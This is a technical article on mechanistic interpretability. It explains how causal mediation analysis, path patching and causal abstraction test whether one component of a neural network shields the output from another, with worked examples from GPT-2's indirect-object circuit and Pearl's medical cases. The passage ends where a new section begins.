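# Testing whether one component of a neural network shields the output from another: causal mediation, causal abstraction and conditional independence

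## What does it mean for one component to shield the output from another?

In a neural network, component B *shields* the output from component A if changing A leaves the output unchanged whenever B keeps the same value. A component is any part of the network whose value a researcher can read and overwrite, such as a single neuron, a whole layer, or a direction in the space of the network's internal values. Such claims are common in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, but researchers usually word them more loosely, saying that A works "through" B, or that B "mediates" or "blocks" A.

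Researchers test such claims in several ways. *Causal mediation analysis*, which grew up in statistics and epidemiology, measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Causal abstraction* compares the network with a small causal model and checks whether the two respond in the same way to matching changes. Other tests check for statistical independence among activations, the numbers a network computes internally, as it runs on ordinary data, so they need no experiment.

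Shielding matters when a developer is deciding which component to monitor or edit. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may have come from an internal concept of toxicity, or from something shallower, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Suppose a developer locates both representations and calls the toxicity concept B and the group mention A. If B shields the refusal from A, then A can affect the refusal only through B, so the developer can monitor or edit B and leave A alone. If B does not, A can still affect the refusal by another route, and a monitor on B will miss it.

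### The network as a causal graph

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps for each token a long vector of numbers, which every layer updates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the *residual stream* and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. The processing happens in attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and in MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which work on one position at a time. Both read from the stream and add their result back into it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update as

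z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z(l) is the stream after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads add and m(l) is what its MLP adds. After the last layer the network rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives the *logits*, one score for each token that could come next.

The residual stream makes shielding difficult because each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it. Whatever A writes stays there until a later component removes it, so it can bypass B. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that every component in a transformer has such a bypass by construction. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in the same layer. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a different kind of network, in which the input can reach the output only through a layer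 of concept representations, so the effect that bypasses those concepts is zero by design. In an ordinary transformer, if a single head shields the output from an earlier one, the shielding is a result of training and has to be found by experiment.

A network's *computation graph* is the diagram of which component feeds which. Mueller and colleagues note that it is, by definition, a full causal graph of how the input becomes the output. Epidemiologists have to argue about which arrows belong in their graphs, but a network's program code determines its arrows. The code does not show how much a given arrow matters, or whether it carries anything important.

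### Reading, overwriting and holding fixed

To read a component, a researcher runs the network on an input and records the component's value. To overwrite it, the researcher replaces that value during a run and lets everything later in the network recompute. This is called an *intervention*, written do(A = a) in causal notation. The new value usually comes from a second run on an altered input, called the *counterfactual input*, while the input under study is called the *clean input*. Replacing a value this way is called *patching*. Researchers also hold B fixed by overwriting it. They force it to a chosen value, often its value on the clean run, so that it can't respond to changes upstream.

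A much-studied example is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". According to Wang et al. (2023), late attention heads called Name Movers copy the name that isn't repeated to the output, and earlier S-Inhibition heads make the Name Movers attend less to the repeated one. If we patch only an S-Inhibition head, a Name Mover recomputes its output, so the change in the model's output combines effects that pass through that Name Mover with effects that bypass it. If we also hold the Name Mover at its clean output, any remaining change must have bypassed it. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) treats these as separate designs because they produce different internal states and can support different conclusions.

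The equivalent is rarely possible in medicine. Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), imagines a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may alter how well the drug works. Isolating the drug's own effect would mean treating each patient while keeping aspirin at the level that patient would have taken untreated. But nobody can observe one patient both treated and untreated from the same starting point, and randomising two groups does not help, since the quantity concerns an individual. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls some outcomes of this nested kind unobservable in any physical experiment.

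With a network, the researcher can run the same prompt twice. The second run starts from exactly the same state as the first and, apart from rounding error, repeats it unless someone intervenes. McGrath and colleagues describe the situation as almost the reverse of ordinary causal analysis, in that the causal model is known down to the last parameter, all the variables can be read at once, and long chains of interventions take little time. A large part of the work is deciding what should count as "A" and "B", because a network's internal numbers have no labels, unlike a patient's aspirin intake, which is a sensible variable before anyone runs a trial.

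### Three things that "B blocks A" can mean

*Shielding* is the strongest reading. A influences B, B influences the output Y, and no other route from A to Y makes any difference.

```
      B
    ↗   ↘
  A       Y
```

Unprotected sex causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection.

In *masking*, A affects the output through a route around B, but B responds to the change in A in a way that cancels that effect. If you only change A and watch the output, masking looks the same as shielding.

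```
      B
    ↗   ↘  (−)
  A ─────→ Y
      (+)
```

Pearl uses the old example of a birth-control pill that may directly promote thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled out, women on the pill would have no more thrombosis than other women, even though the pill would still be affecting their blood.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy network in which Y = A + B. If B = −A, Y is zero whatever the value of A, but Y changes one for one with A when B is frozen, so B was masking A's effect. When B instead shields Y from A, as in B = A and Y = B, Y follows A while B is free to change and stops following it once B is frozen. An experiment that never freezes B therefore can't distinguish masking from a component that has no effect, and it provides little evidence about shielding.

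Masking can be substantial in real language models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) silenced the attention heads that retrieve the answer name in prompts like the one about Mary and John. They compared models from the Pythia family, which share their training data, after removing 0.5 logits of the heads' direct contribution to the correct name's lead over the wrong one. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network made up about 0.55 logits, so the lead rose slightly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the lead fell by about 0.38 logits. Judged by the output alone, the small model's retrieval heads would look useless. Here B consists of many later components plus the final rescaling, and some of those components were barely active before the heads were silenced. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) follows one such backup head in GPT-2 small,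 whose direct contribution to the right name rises from +0.07 to +0.21 when the main Name Movers are removed. Masking is a problem for a developer who plans to edit B, because the edit may remove the compensation and let A's effect reach the output.

*Screening off* is a statement about data. B screens A off from Y if, among cases with the same value of B, knowing A gives no further help in predicting Y:

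P(Y | A, B) = P(Y | B)

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term in a book of 1956. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) explains, Reichenbach saw that more than one causal structure produces the pattern. The HIV chain does. So does a common cause:

```
      B
    ↙   ↘
  A       Y
```

A drop in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and also brings a storm. Once we know the pressure, reading the barometer doesn't help us predict the weather any better. The definition doesn't require anyone to intervene on the barometer. It refers to a distribution of cases, so whether B shields the output from A can change with the data. If A never varies in a dataset once B is known, B will count as shielding the output from A, however the network is wired.

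If a component has no effect on the output, every other component shields the output from it. Pushing the barometer's mercury up or down, for example, has no effect on storms, so any variable shields the storm from the barometer, even an unrelated one. To show that A acts through B, a researcher therefore has to check both that changing A changes the output when B is free to respond, and that it no longer does when B is held fixed.

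### The definition

Take one input. Write Y(a, b) for the output when the researcher sets A to a and B to b and lets every other component recompute. Then B shields Y from A if

Y(a, b) = Y(a′, b)

for all a, a′ and b in the stated ranges, on every input in the stated set. In practice the equality holds up to a tolerance, which the researcher also has to choose.

This is close to the negation of a definition in Pearl's paper, where A has a *controlled direct effect* on Y in a given situation if, for some setting of the other variables, changing A from one value to another changes Y. Shielding means that no such setting and pair of values exist, except that Pearl freezes all the other variables and the definition above freezes only B. This matters when A acts through a third component C. Freezing all the other variables blocks that route, so A appears to have no direct effect. Freezing only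 B leaves the route through C open, so the test can detect influence that someone relying on B as the only checkpoint needs to know about. The arrow from A to Y in the masking diagram represents every route that avoids B, however many other components lie along it.

The definition covers all values and all inputs in the stated ranges, so a single exception refutes the claim that B shields the output from A. The claim is also incomplete until someone specifies the components, the output measure, the inputs and the values.

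The choice of components can make the claim trivially true. Let B be the entire residual stream after layer 10, at every token position. Later layers have no other input, so B shields the output from everything in the first ten layers, but we learn nothing about the model from this. McGrath and colleagues give a similar but more useful fact, that a component at an earlier token can affect the final prediction only through at least one attention head, because nothing else carries information between positions. The outputs of all the attention heads at the last position therefore together shield the prediction from that component. Any one of those heads may well not shield it, and the interesting claims are those in which B is small.

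Whether B shields the output from A can depend on how the output is measured. Work on the Mary-and-John task usually reports a logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Suppose that, with B fixed, changing A raises only these two scores, and by the same amount. The difference stays the same, so B shields it from A. But both names become more probable and every other word less probable, so B does not shield the full distribution over next tokens.

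The choice of inputs matters because many components perform their function only on certain prompts. For example, GPT-2 small has heads that detect a repeated name. A test that uses only prompts without repeated names could easily show some B shielding the output from these heads, even though the heads had nothing to detect. More generally, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes a component's measured importance as a random variable that depends on the joint distribution of clean and counterfactual inputs.

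The last of the four is the range of values at which the mediator may be fixed, which is probably the easiest to forget. In an example from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only if aspirin is present. If aspirin is held at zero, the drug has no effect, so aspirin appears to shield recovery from the drug, but the drug does work if aspirin is held at one tablet. Both results are correct. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) notes that there is a separate controlled direct effect for each value at which the mediator can be fixed. Shielding requires this effect to be zero at every value in the stated range.

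The values given to A matter just as much, and in a network they depend on the counterfactual input. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each of the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small in turn. One early head ranked second in importance when the counterfactual prompt contained three unrelated names, but fell out of the top 26 when the prompt only swapped the two names. Presumably the swap hardly changes what that head responds to, because the prompt still contains a repeated name.

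The size of the change also matters. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied models that judge statements true or false. They moved a key neuron in measured steps from its clean value towards, and then past, the value it takes on the opposite statement. Most of the later components they tested responded roughly in proportion to the step up to that opposite value, after which the response levelled off. The usual ways of knocking out a component (setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on some other prompt) are steps of different and uncontrolled sizes on this scale. Two researchers who both report having "removed" A may therefore have tested different ranges of a, and one's finding of shielding need not hold for the other.

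Kadu and colleagues' conclusion about S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers is an example of a fully specified claim. They limit it to GPT-2 small, the published pairs of heads, runs in which they force the Name Mover's output, and the grid of values they tested, with the logit difference as the measure. They add that this design leaves open whether the S-Inhibition head changes the Name Mover's output, because that output is forced.

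## How does mediation analysis measure a shielded effect?

So far we have asked only whether changing A changes the output when B is fixed. Mediation analysis measures how much of A's effect on the output goes through B and how much bypasses B. If B shields the output from A, the part that bypasses B is zero. But there is more than one reasonable way to split the effect, and the part that bypasses B can be zero under one split and nonzero under another.

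### The effects and their formulas

The method comes from epidemiology. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992), Robins and Greenland tried to separate the direct effect of an exposure from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Pearl later gave definitions of both effects that work in any causal model, linear or not.

One of Pearl's examples is a lawsuit over sex discrimination in hiring. Let A be an applicant's sex, B the applicant's qualifications and Y the hiring decision. Sex may affect the decision through qualifications, and the employer may also treat equally qualified men and women differently. The court considers only the second effect. Pearl quotes a ruling that the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same".

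Write a′ for the starting value of A (male, in Pearl's version) and a for the new value (female). B(a) is the value B takes of its own accord when A is a. As before, Y(a, b) is the output with A at a and B at b. The *total effect* lets B respond to the change in A:

TE = Y(a, B(a)) − Y(a′, B(a′))

The *controlled direct effect* keeps B at one chosen value b throughout. In the example, it compares a woman and a man who both have qualifications b:

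CDE(b) = Y(a, b) − Y(a′, b)

The *natural direct effect* keeps B at whatever value it would have had anyway, before the change in A:

NDE = Y(a, B(a′)) − Y(a′, B(a′))

Here the employer treats men's applications as though they came from women, but the men keep their own qualifications. Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive and the natural effect descriptive. They suit different decisions. A doctor deciding whether patients on a drug should take aspirin needs the controlled effect at each dose of aspirin. A company that wants to reformulate the drug to stop it causing headaches needs the natural effect, because patients will still take whatever aspirin they take for other reasons.

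An indirect effect is harder to define. Fixing B blocks the route through B, but no variable sits on the direct arrow from A to Y, so there is nothing to fix that would block the direct route and leave the other open. Pearl's solution is to leave A where it was and give B the value it would have taken if A had changed:

Y(a′, B(a)) − Y(a′, B(a′))

This is the change in men's hiring if men had the qualifications that women have.

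As with shielding, "direct" covers every route that avoids B. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the natural direct effect in the same way.

### One name for two quantities

Pearl calls the last formula the natural indirect effect. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele uses that name for something else, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out. Following Robins and Greenland, VanderWeele calls Pearl's quantity the *pure indirect effect*, and defines the *natural indirect effect* with A at its new value:

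PIE = Y(a′, B(a)) − Y(a′, B(a′))

NIE = Y(a, B(a)) − Y(a, B(a′))

From here on, both names have VanderWeele's meaning. The term "natural direct effect" is unambiguous, since it refers to the same quantity that VanderWeele's followers call the pure direct effect.

With these definitions, TE = NDE + NIE in every system, because the term Y(a, B(a′)) cancels. NDE + PIE equals TE only if changing B has the same effect on Y at both values of A, as in a linear system. Otherwise NIE and PIE differ by an interaction effect, which arises only when A and B change together.

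*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which the pure and natural indirect effects differ greatly. A drug activates a protein, and then the drug and the protein attack the disease together. Neither affects the disease without the other. Giving an untreated patient the activated protein achieves nothing, so the pure indirect effect is zero. Blocking the protein in a treated patient removes the whole benefit, so the natural indirect effect equals the total effect. A researcher could therefore correctly report that the protein mediates none of the drug's effect or all of it, depending on the definition used.

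The same ambiguity exists in interpretability. Mueller and colleagues give the formula now common in the field, which is the output of a normal run minus the output of the same run with the mediator overwritten. Whether this is a natural or a pure indirect effect depends on which input is treated as the starting point. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the clean input as a and the counterfactual input as a′. Patching a counterfactual value into the clean run (*noising*) then measures the natural indirect effect, and patching a clean value into the counterfactual run (*denoising*) measures the pure one. Swapping the input labels turns the result of the same noising runs into a pure indirect effect with its sign reversed. In experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, ranking a model's attention heads by each effect sometimes produced almost unrelated orders.

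### Why a network gives exact answers

In medicine, Y(a, B(a′)) is the outcome for a person who receives the treatment but whose mediator behaves as if they hadn't. Pearl's aspirin example shows that this kind of outcome cannot be observed in patients. Even a randomised crossover trial, in which the same patients receive both treatments at different times, never includes this mixed case, and Robins and Greenland showed that such a trial cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. They also showed that adjusting statistically for the intermediate variable, the most common method at the time, can give a biased answer.

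Pearl's way round this is to assume that, among people who are alike in certain measured respects, the outcome a person would have with the drug and a given dose of aspirin is independent of how much aspirin that person would take without the drug. In the simplest case the natural direct effect is then an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each value of the mediator is among the untreated:

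NDE = Σ CDE(b) · P(B = b | a′), summed over b

A trial that randomises both the drug and the aspirin can estimate the controlled effects. No trial can check the assumption, because it relates what happens to a person under treatment to what the same person would have done without treatment. Naimi et al. (2014) call assumptions like this "cross-world" and count them among the reasons natural effects are hard to interpret.

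If the assumption is false, the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose half of all patients take aspirin whether or not they are given the drug, and the drug would help them only if they stopped. The other half never take aspirin, and the drug would help them only if they started. If everyone keeps to their habit, the drug helps nobody, so the natural direct effect is zero. But in a trial that randomises both the drug and aspirin, the drug will help half the patients whether or not they are assigned aspirin. The formula will therefore give an effect of one half, and nothing in the trial's data would reveal the mistake.

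A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt, so measuring Y(a, B(a′)) takes only two runs. The first records B(a′), and the second forces B to that value. If the patients above were prompts, the researcher would find the zero effect for each one separately.

### Changing the input: gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to language models, and according to Mueller and colleagues their work is what made causal methods popular in interpretability. It concerned gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. When Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the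 total effect as the proportional change in this ratio:

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

They repeated this for 169 professions in 17 sentence templates, which gave 2,873 examples. The total effect averaged about 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version. In a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights it was only 0.12, so the bias came from training.

They then treated each neuron at the profession word as a mediator. They measured the direct effect by changing "nurse" to "man" while keeping the neuron at its "nurse" value. They measured the indirect effect by leaving "nurse" in place and giving the neuron the value it takes for "man". They called this a natural indirect effect, following Pearl. With "nurse" as the starting point, it is a pure indirect effect in VanderWeele's terms.

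Overwriting about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of overwriting all of them. However, adding up the neurons' separate effects does not give their joint effect. In GPT-2 small, the separate indirect effects added up to 4.0, whereas overwriting all the neurons at once gave 112.3. The larger figure is the total effect, because giving every neuron at that word its "man" value amounts to changing the word. Together, the neurons shield the output in the same trivial way as the full residual stream.

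For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". The intervention here was to change "she" to "he". The effects were much smaller, averaging 0.249 in GPT-2 small after they dropped examples with negative or very small effects, and 0.115 without this filter. Intervening on ten of the model's 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and the first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5.

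In every version of GPT-2 except the smallest, the indirect effect through all the heads together was larger than the direct effect. But the direct effect was not zero, so the heads as a group did not shield the output from the change of pronoun. This may be partly because Vig and colleagues overwrote only the attention weights, which set how strongly the pronoun attends to each word, and not what the heads copy from those words.

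The direct and indirect effects of attention heads nearly added up to the total effect, which was surprising because the model is highly nonlinear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2026) suggest that this happened because the two prompts differ by a single pronoun. The activations therefore change very little, and even a nonlinear network behaves almost linearly over such small changes. The result is therefore weak evidence that effects will add up when the prompts differ more.

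In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) applied the same design to transformers they trained from scratch on sequences in which the third token repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). To find where the model represents the rule, they patched activations between contexts that followed different rules. Patching measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the two inputs, so they used contexts with the same third token to ensure that an effect at that position could not come from the token itself. They traced the effect to three attention heads in one layer. They also found an effect at the last position, but did not count it as clear evidence about the rule because the token there differed too.

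### Changing a component instead of the input

Vig and colleagues, like Li and Webb, change the input and measure which component carries the change to the output. To test whether B shields the output Y from A, a researcher has to change A instead and check whether B carries that change. Suppose that A and B both copy the input X, and Y = A + B. When X goes from 0 to 1, Y rises by 2, and B carries half of the rise. But B does not shield Y from A, because B doesn't respond when only A changes. Now suppose that A copies X, B copies A, a third component C equals 9X, and Y = B + C. B carries only a tenth of the input's effect, but it shields Y from A perfectly. A component's score in a study like that of Vig and colleagues is therefore no evidence for or against shielding.

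The prompt about Mary and John illustrates the runs needed to test for shielding. Let A be an S-Inhibition head and B a Name Mover. The researcher first runs the counterfactual prompt and records A's value, a′. All the other runs use the clean prompt.

| Run | S-Inhibition head (A) | Name Mover (B) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left alone, at a | left alone, at B(a) | Y(a, B(a)) |
| 2 | patched to a′ | recomputes, to B(a′) | Y(a′, B(a′)) |
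| 3 | patched to a′ | forced to B(a) | Y(a′, B(a)) |
| 4 | left alone, at a | forced to B(a′) | Y(a, B(a′)) |

Every effect defined above is a difference between two of these outputs:

- Run 1 minus run 2 is the total effect of A.
- Run 1 minus run 3 is the controlled direct effect with B at its clean value.
- Run 4 minus run 2 is the natural direct effect, which here is also the controlled direct effect with B at B(a′).
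- Run 1 minus run 4 is the natural indirect effect.
- Run 3 minus run 2 is the pure indirect effect.

Run 2 must come before run 4, because only run 2 provides B(a′), the value B takes when the researcher changes A and nothing else. B's value on the counterfactual prompt is not a substitute, because everything upstream of B differs on that prompt, not just A. Using it in run 4 would measure how much of the effect of changing the prompt passes through B, as in the work of Vig and colleagues, rather than how much of A's effect does. Path patching extends the same idea to longer and more selective routes.

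If B shields the output from A, run 3 must give the same output as run 1, and run 4 the same as run 2. Many experiments include only runs 1 and 2, or only runs 1 to 3. Kadu and colleagues note that patching the two heads one at a time generally doesn't produce the state in which A has changed and B keeps its clean value, or the states in which the researcher sets both. When they patch A alone, they set A's value, but the network computes B's. Their experiment on S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers includes the runs with B at its clean value, plus 256 combinations of values for the two heads on each prompt.

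### What one held value can hide

Leaving out run 4 can produce a false finding of shielding. Take a tiny network in which B copies A, and B also works as a gate on A's route to the output:

B = A

Y = 3A(1 − B)

The gate is open when B is 0, so Y equals 3A, and shut when B is 1, so Y is 0 whatever A is. Suppose A is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual input. In run 1, A and B are both 1 and Y is 0. In run 2, A changes to 0, which changes B to 0, and Y is still 0, so the total effect is 0. In run 3, A is 0, B is held at its clean value of 1, and Y is again 0. A researcher who stops here has changed A and seen no change in Y. In run 4, A is 1, B is forced to 0, and Y is 3.

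So A's direct effect is 3 when B is held at 0, and 0 when B is held at 1. This is masking, because raising A also raises B, which blocks A's effect on the output. The reverse happens with Pearl's patient for whom the drug works only with aspirin, where the direct effect appears only when the mediator is raised. Whether the gate appears to shield the output also depends on which prompt the researcher calls clean. If A is 0 on the clean prompt, B is 0 too, and holding B there gives the full effect of 3.

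The total effect is zero, so a careful researcher would not claim that A acts through B. The total effect is no longer zero if B also adds to the output directly, as in Y = 3A(1 − B) + B. Changing A now changes the output by 1 when B is free to respond, and by 0 when B is held at its clean value of 1. Both checks from the previous section therefore support shielding, even though A still has a direct effect of 3 when B is 0.

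The table compares both versions of the gate with a true chain and with Pearl and Mackenzie's drug. In every column, B = A, and A goes from 0 to 1.

| | Chain: Y = B | Gate: Y = 3A(1 − B) | Gate plus B: Y = 3A(1 − B) + B | Drug and protein: Y = AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct effect, B at 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Direct effect, B at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Natural indirect effect | 1 | −3 | −2 | 1 |
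| Pure indirect effect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B shields the output from A only in the chain, which is also the only example where both indirect effects equal the total effect. In the gate plus B, only the pure indirect effect equals the total, so a denoising experiment that restored B alone would recover the whole effect and suggest complete mediation. With the drug and protein, only the natural indirect effect equals the total, and a noising experiment would also suggest complete mediation. The definitions imply that the natural indirect effect equals the total exactly when A has no direct effect with B held at B(a′), and that the pure indirect effect equals the total exactly when A has no direct effect with B held at B(a).

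Even then, the four runs test only the two values that B takes on its own. B has no other values in these toy networks, but an attention head in GPT-2 small adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream, and no set of runs can cover all the values that vector could take.

### Removing the bypass by design

A network's architecture can settle what runs cannot. The model in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* starts from a trained network, which the researchers freeze. They cut it off at its last internal layer and feed that layer into a new module that produces one vector for each of a list of human concepts. In their flight task, where one aircraft has to follow another, the concepts are lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. A final attention layer computes the output from these vectors and receives nothing else. The causal graph is a chain:

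input → frozen network → concept vectors → output

In this chain, the effect that bypasses the concepts is zero by design, because the frozen network's only route to the output runs through them. A gate like the one above therefore can't occur between the network and the output.

The design guarantees that the whole set of concept vectors shields the output. It doesn't guarantee that the right concept carries the effect, and the researchers found that the right concept often doesn't. They measured how far the output moves when they swap individual concept vectors between similar inputs, and what share of that movement comes from concepts labelled as present. In the flight task, the share was 94.5% for their model and 50.0% for an earlier design, although the earlier design also identified its concepts with over 90% accuracy. Two of the four concepts are present at any time, so an even spread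 of the effect would give 50%. For a model that classifies birds by attributes such as a yellow belly, they switched each attribute off in turn. Present attributes carried 91.3% of the effect in their model and 41.6% in a standard *concept bottleneck model*, which also predicts the species from its attributes.

They added a placebo concept to the flight model. Without the extra training objectives they had designed to make the right concepts carry the effect, the placebo carried 98.2% of it. With those objectives, it still carried 28.2%. A developer who trusted the architecture alone could monitor four sensible concepts while nearly all of the influence on the output passed through a fifth.

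A concept vector's length encodes whether the concept is present, and its direction can encode how the concept appears in a particular input. Two inputs can therefore have the same concept labels and still lead to different outputs, so the labels do not shield the output from the frozen network, even though the vectors do.

The guarantee also covers only the new model, which does not use the frozen network's original output layer. Its new layers learn to imitate the original network's behaviour, possibly through different computations. The imitation can also be inexact. In a car-racing task, the mean squared error of the new model's actions was 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier design, although both could drive the track.

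## How can one route through a transformer be blocked and the others left open?

When a researcher overwrites a component, every later component that reads it receives the new value. The four runs in the previous section also forced the mediator B, which separates the routes through B from those that avoid it. But they can't separate two routes that both avoid B, or show whether A affected B directly or through a third component.

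Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, illustrate the problem with a network of two layers, f0 and f1, which both add to a residual stream:

Y = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x appears four times because it has four routes to the output. Two of them pass through f0, since f1 reads f0's result and the same result also goes straight into the final sum. Patching f0 with its value on a counterfactual input x′ changes both. To change only what f1 reads, we have to give f0 two values in the same calculation:

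Y = f1(f0(x′) + x) + f0(x) + x

This is *path patching*, which means overwriting a component's value only as chosen later components read it.

### Senders, receivers and frozen heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find out how GPT-2 small completes prompts like the one about Mary and John. They choose a *sender*, which is an attention head, and one or more *receivers*, usually inputs to later heads. An attention head takes queries, keys and values as input. It compares the query at the current token with the keys at that token and the earlier ones, and attends most to the tokens whose keys match best. It then copies the values from those tokens.

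The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and record the sender's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and record the output of every attention head.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender at its counterfactual output and every other head frozen at its clean output. Let the MLPs and the normalisation steps recompute, and record what the receivers would now read.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender left alone. Force the receivers to the values recorded in run 3, and let everything after them recompute.

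The effect of the route from sender to receiver is the difference between the output of run 4 and the normal clean output. Wang and colleagues average this difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts. If the receiver is the final residual stream, it measures the sender's effect on the logits that doesn't pass through any other head.

Wang and colleagues call this a direct effect, but run 3 lets the MLPs respond, so an effect that passes through several MLPs still counts as direct. Other choices of what to freeze give other answers. Suppose a head A feeds an MLP, M = 2A, and a later head, C = 3A, and the output is Y = A + M + C. If we raise A by 1, the output changes as follows:

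| Frozen components | Change in Y |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| C (all other heads, as in Wang and colleagues) | 3 |
| M | 4 |
| C and M | 1 |

To test whether M shields the output from A, we need the third row, where only M is frozen. The second row includes the effect through M, and the last row leaves out the route through C.

The normalisation steps rescale the whole residual stream according to its size, so a change in one component alters how much every other component contributes. The direct effect includes this side effect only if the researcher lets the scaling factors be recomputed instead of freezing them.

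### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues call their task indirect object identification because the model has to complete a sentence such as "John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". They built prompts from 15 templates and random names. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. They traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups. In their numbering, head 7.3 is head 3 of layer 7, counting from zero.

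| Group | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token heads (2.2, 4.11) | token after the first "John" | record that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate Token heads | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal the repeat |
| Induction heads | second "John" | signal the repeat by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | last token | make the Name Movers attend less to "John" |
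| Name Movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | last token | copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative Name Movers (10.7, 11.10) | last token | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Movers | last token | copy the name if the Name Movers fail |

They found these groups by working backwards from the output. The counterfactual prompts contained three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. When the receiver was the final residual stream, only a few heads had large effects. Patching the three Name Movers reduced the correct name's lead, and patching the two Negative Name Movers increased it.

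Wang and colleagues then made the Name Movers' queries the receivers. Patching the route from each of four heads to these queries significantly reduced the lead, and they named these four the S-Inhibition heads. When they patched the routes from all four at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

This shows that the query route matters, but not that it is the only one. Wang and colleagues did not use the Name Movers' keys or values as receivers, because they reasoned that the Name Movers copy whatever the values contain and that "Mary" comes too early for its key to hold much information about the task. A stronger reason is that the S-Inhibition heads act at the last token and GPT-2 never passes information to earlier tokens, so these heads cannot change the keys or values at "Mary" or "John". The experiment does not show how much of the S-Inhibition heads'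 effect bypasses the Name Movers.

To measure what the S-Inhibition heads transmit, Wang and colleagues went back to patching the heads' whole outputs, because path patching with all other heads frozen would have excluded interactions among the heads that write names into the output. Their counterfactual prompts separated the signal for which name is repeated from the signal for where it first appeared. The table gives the correct name's average lead, in logits, after patching all four heads.

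| Name signal | Position signal unchanged | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting both signals made the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". If P is the position signal (1 if unchanged, −1 if inverted) and N is the name signal (1, 0 or −1), the lead of "Mary" over "John" is roughly 2.31P + 0.99N, with an average error of 7% of the original lead, so position matters more than the name. These figures include effects through every route out of the four heads, not just the route into the queries.

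The position signal comes from earlier heads. When Wang and colleagues patched the Duplicate Token and Induction heads with an altered position signal, the drop was at least 88% of the one they saw when they patched the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop. The effect passed mainly through the S-Inhibition heads' values. Two Duplicate Token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, also had an effect in the opposite direction through the S-Inhibition heads' keys. Overwriting either head completely would show only the net effect, because its effects through the keys and values would partly mask each other.

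The 26 heads reproduced 87% of the model's average lead when Wang and colleagues set all the other heads to average values. But the circuit does not fully account for the routes. When they searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently, they found differences of up to 3.09 logits. One difficulty is that backup heads take over when all three Name Movers are silenced, so the lead falls by only 5%.

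### Testing a whole set of routes

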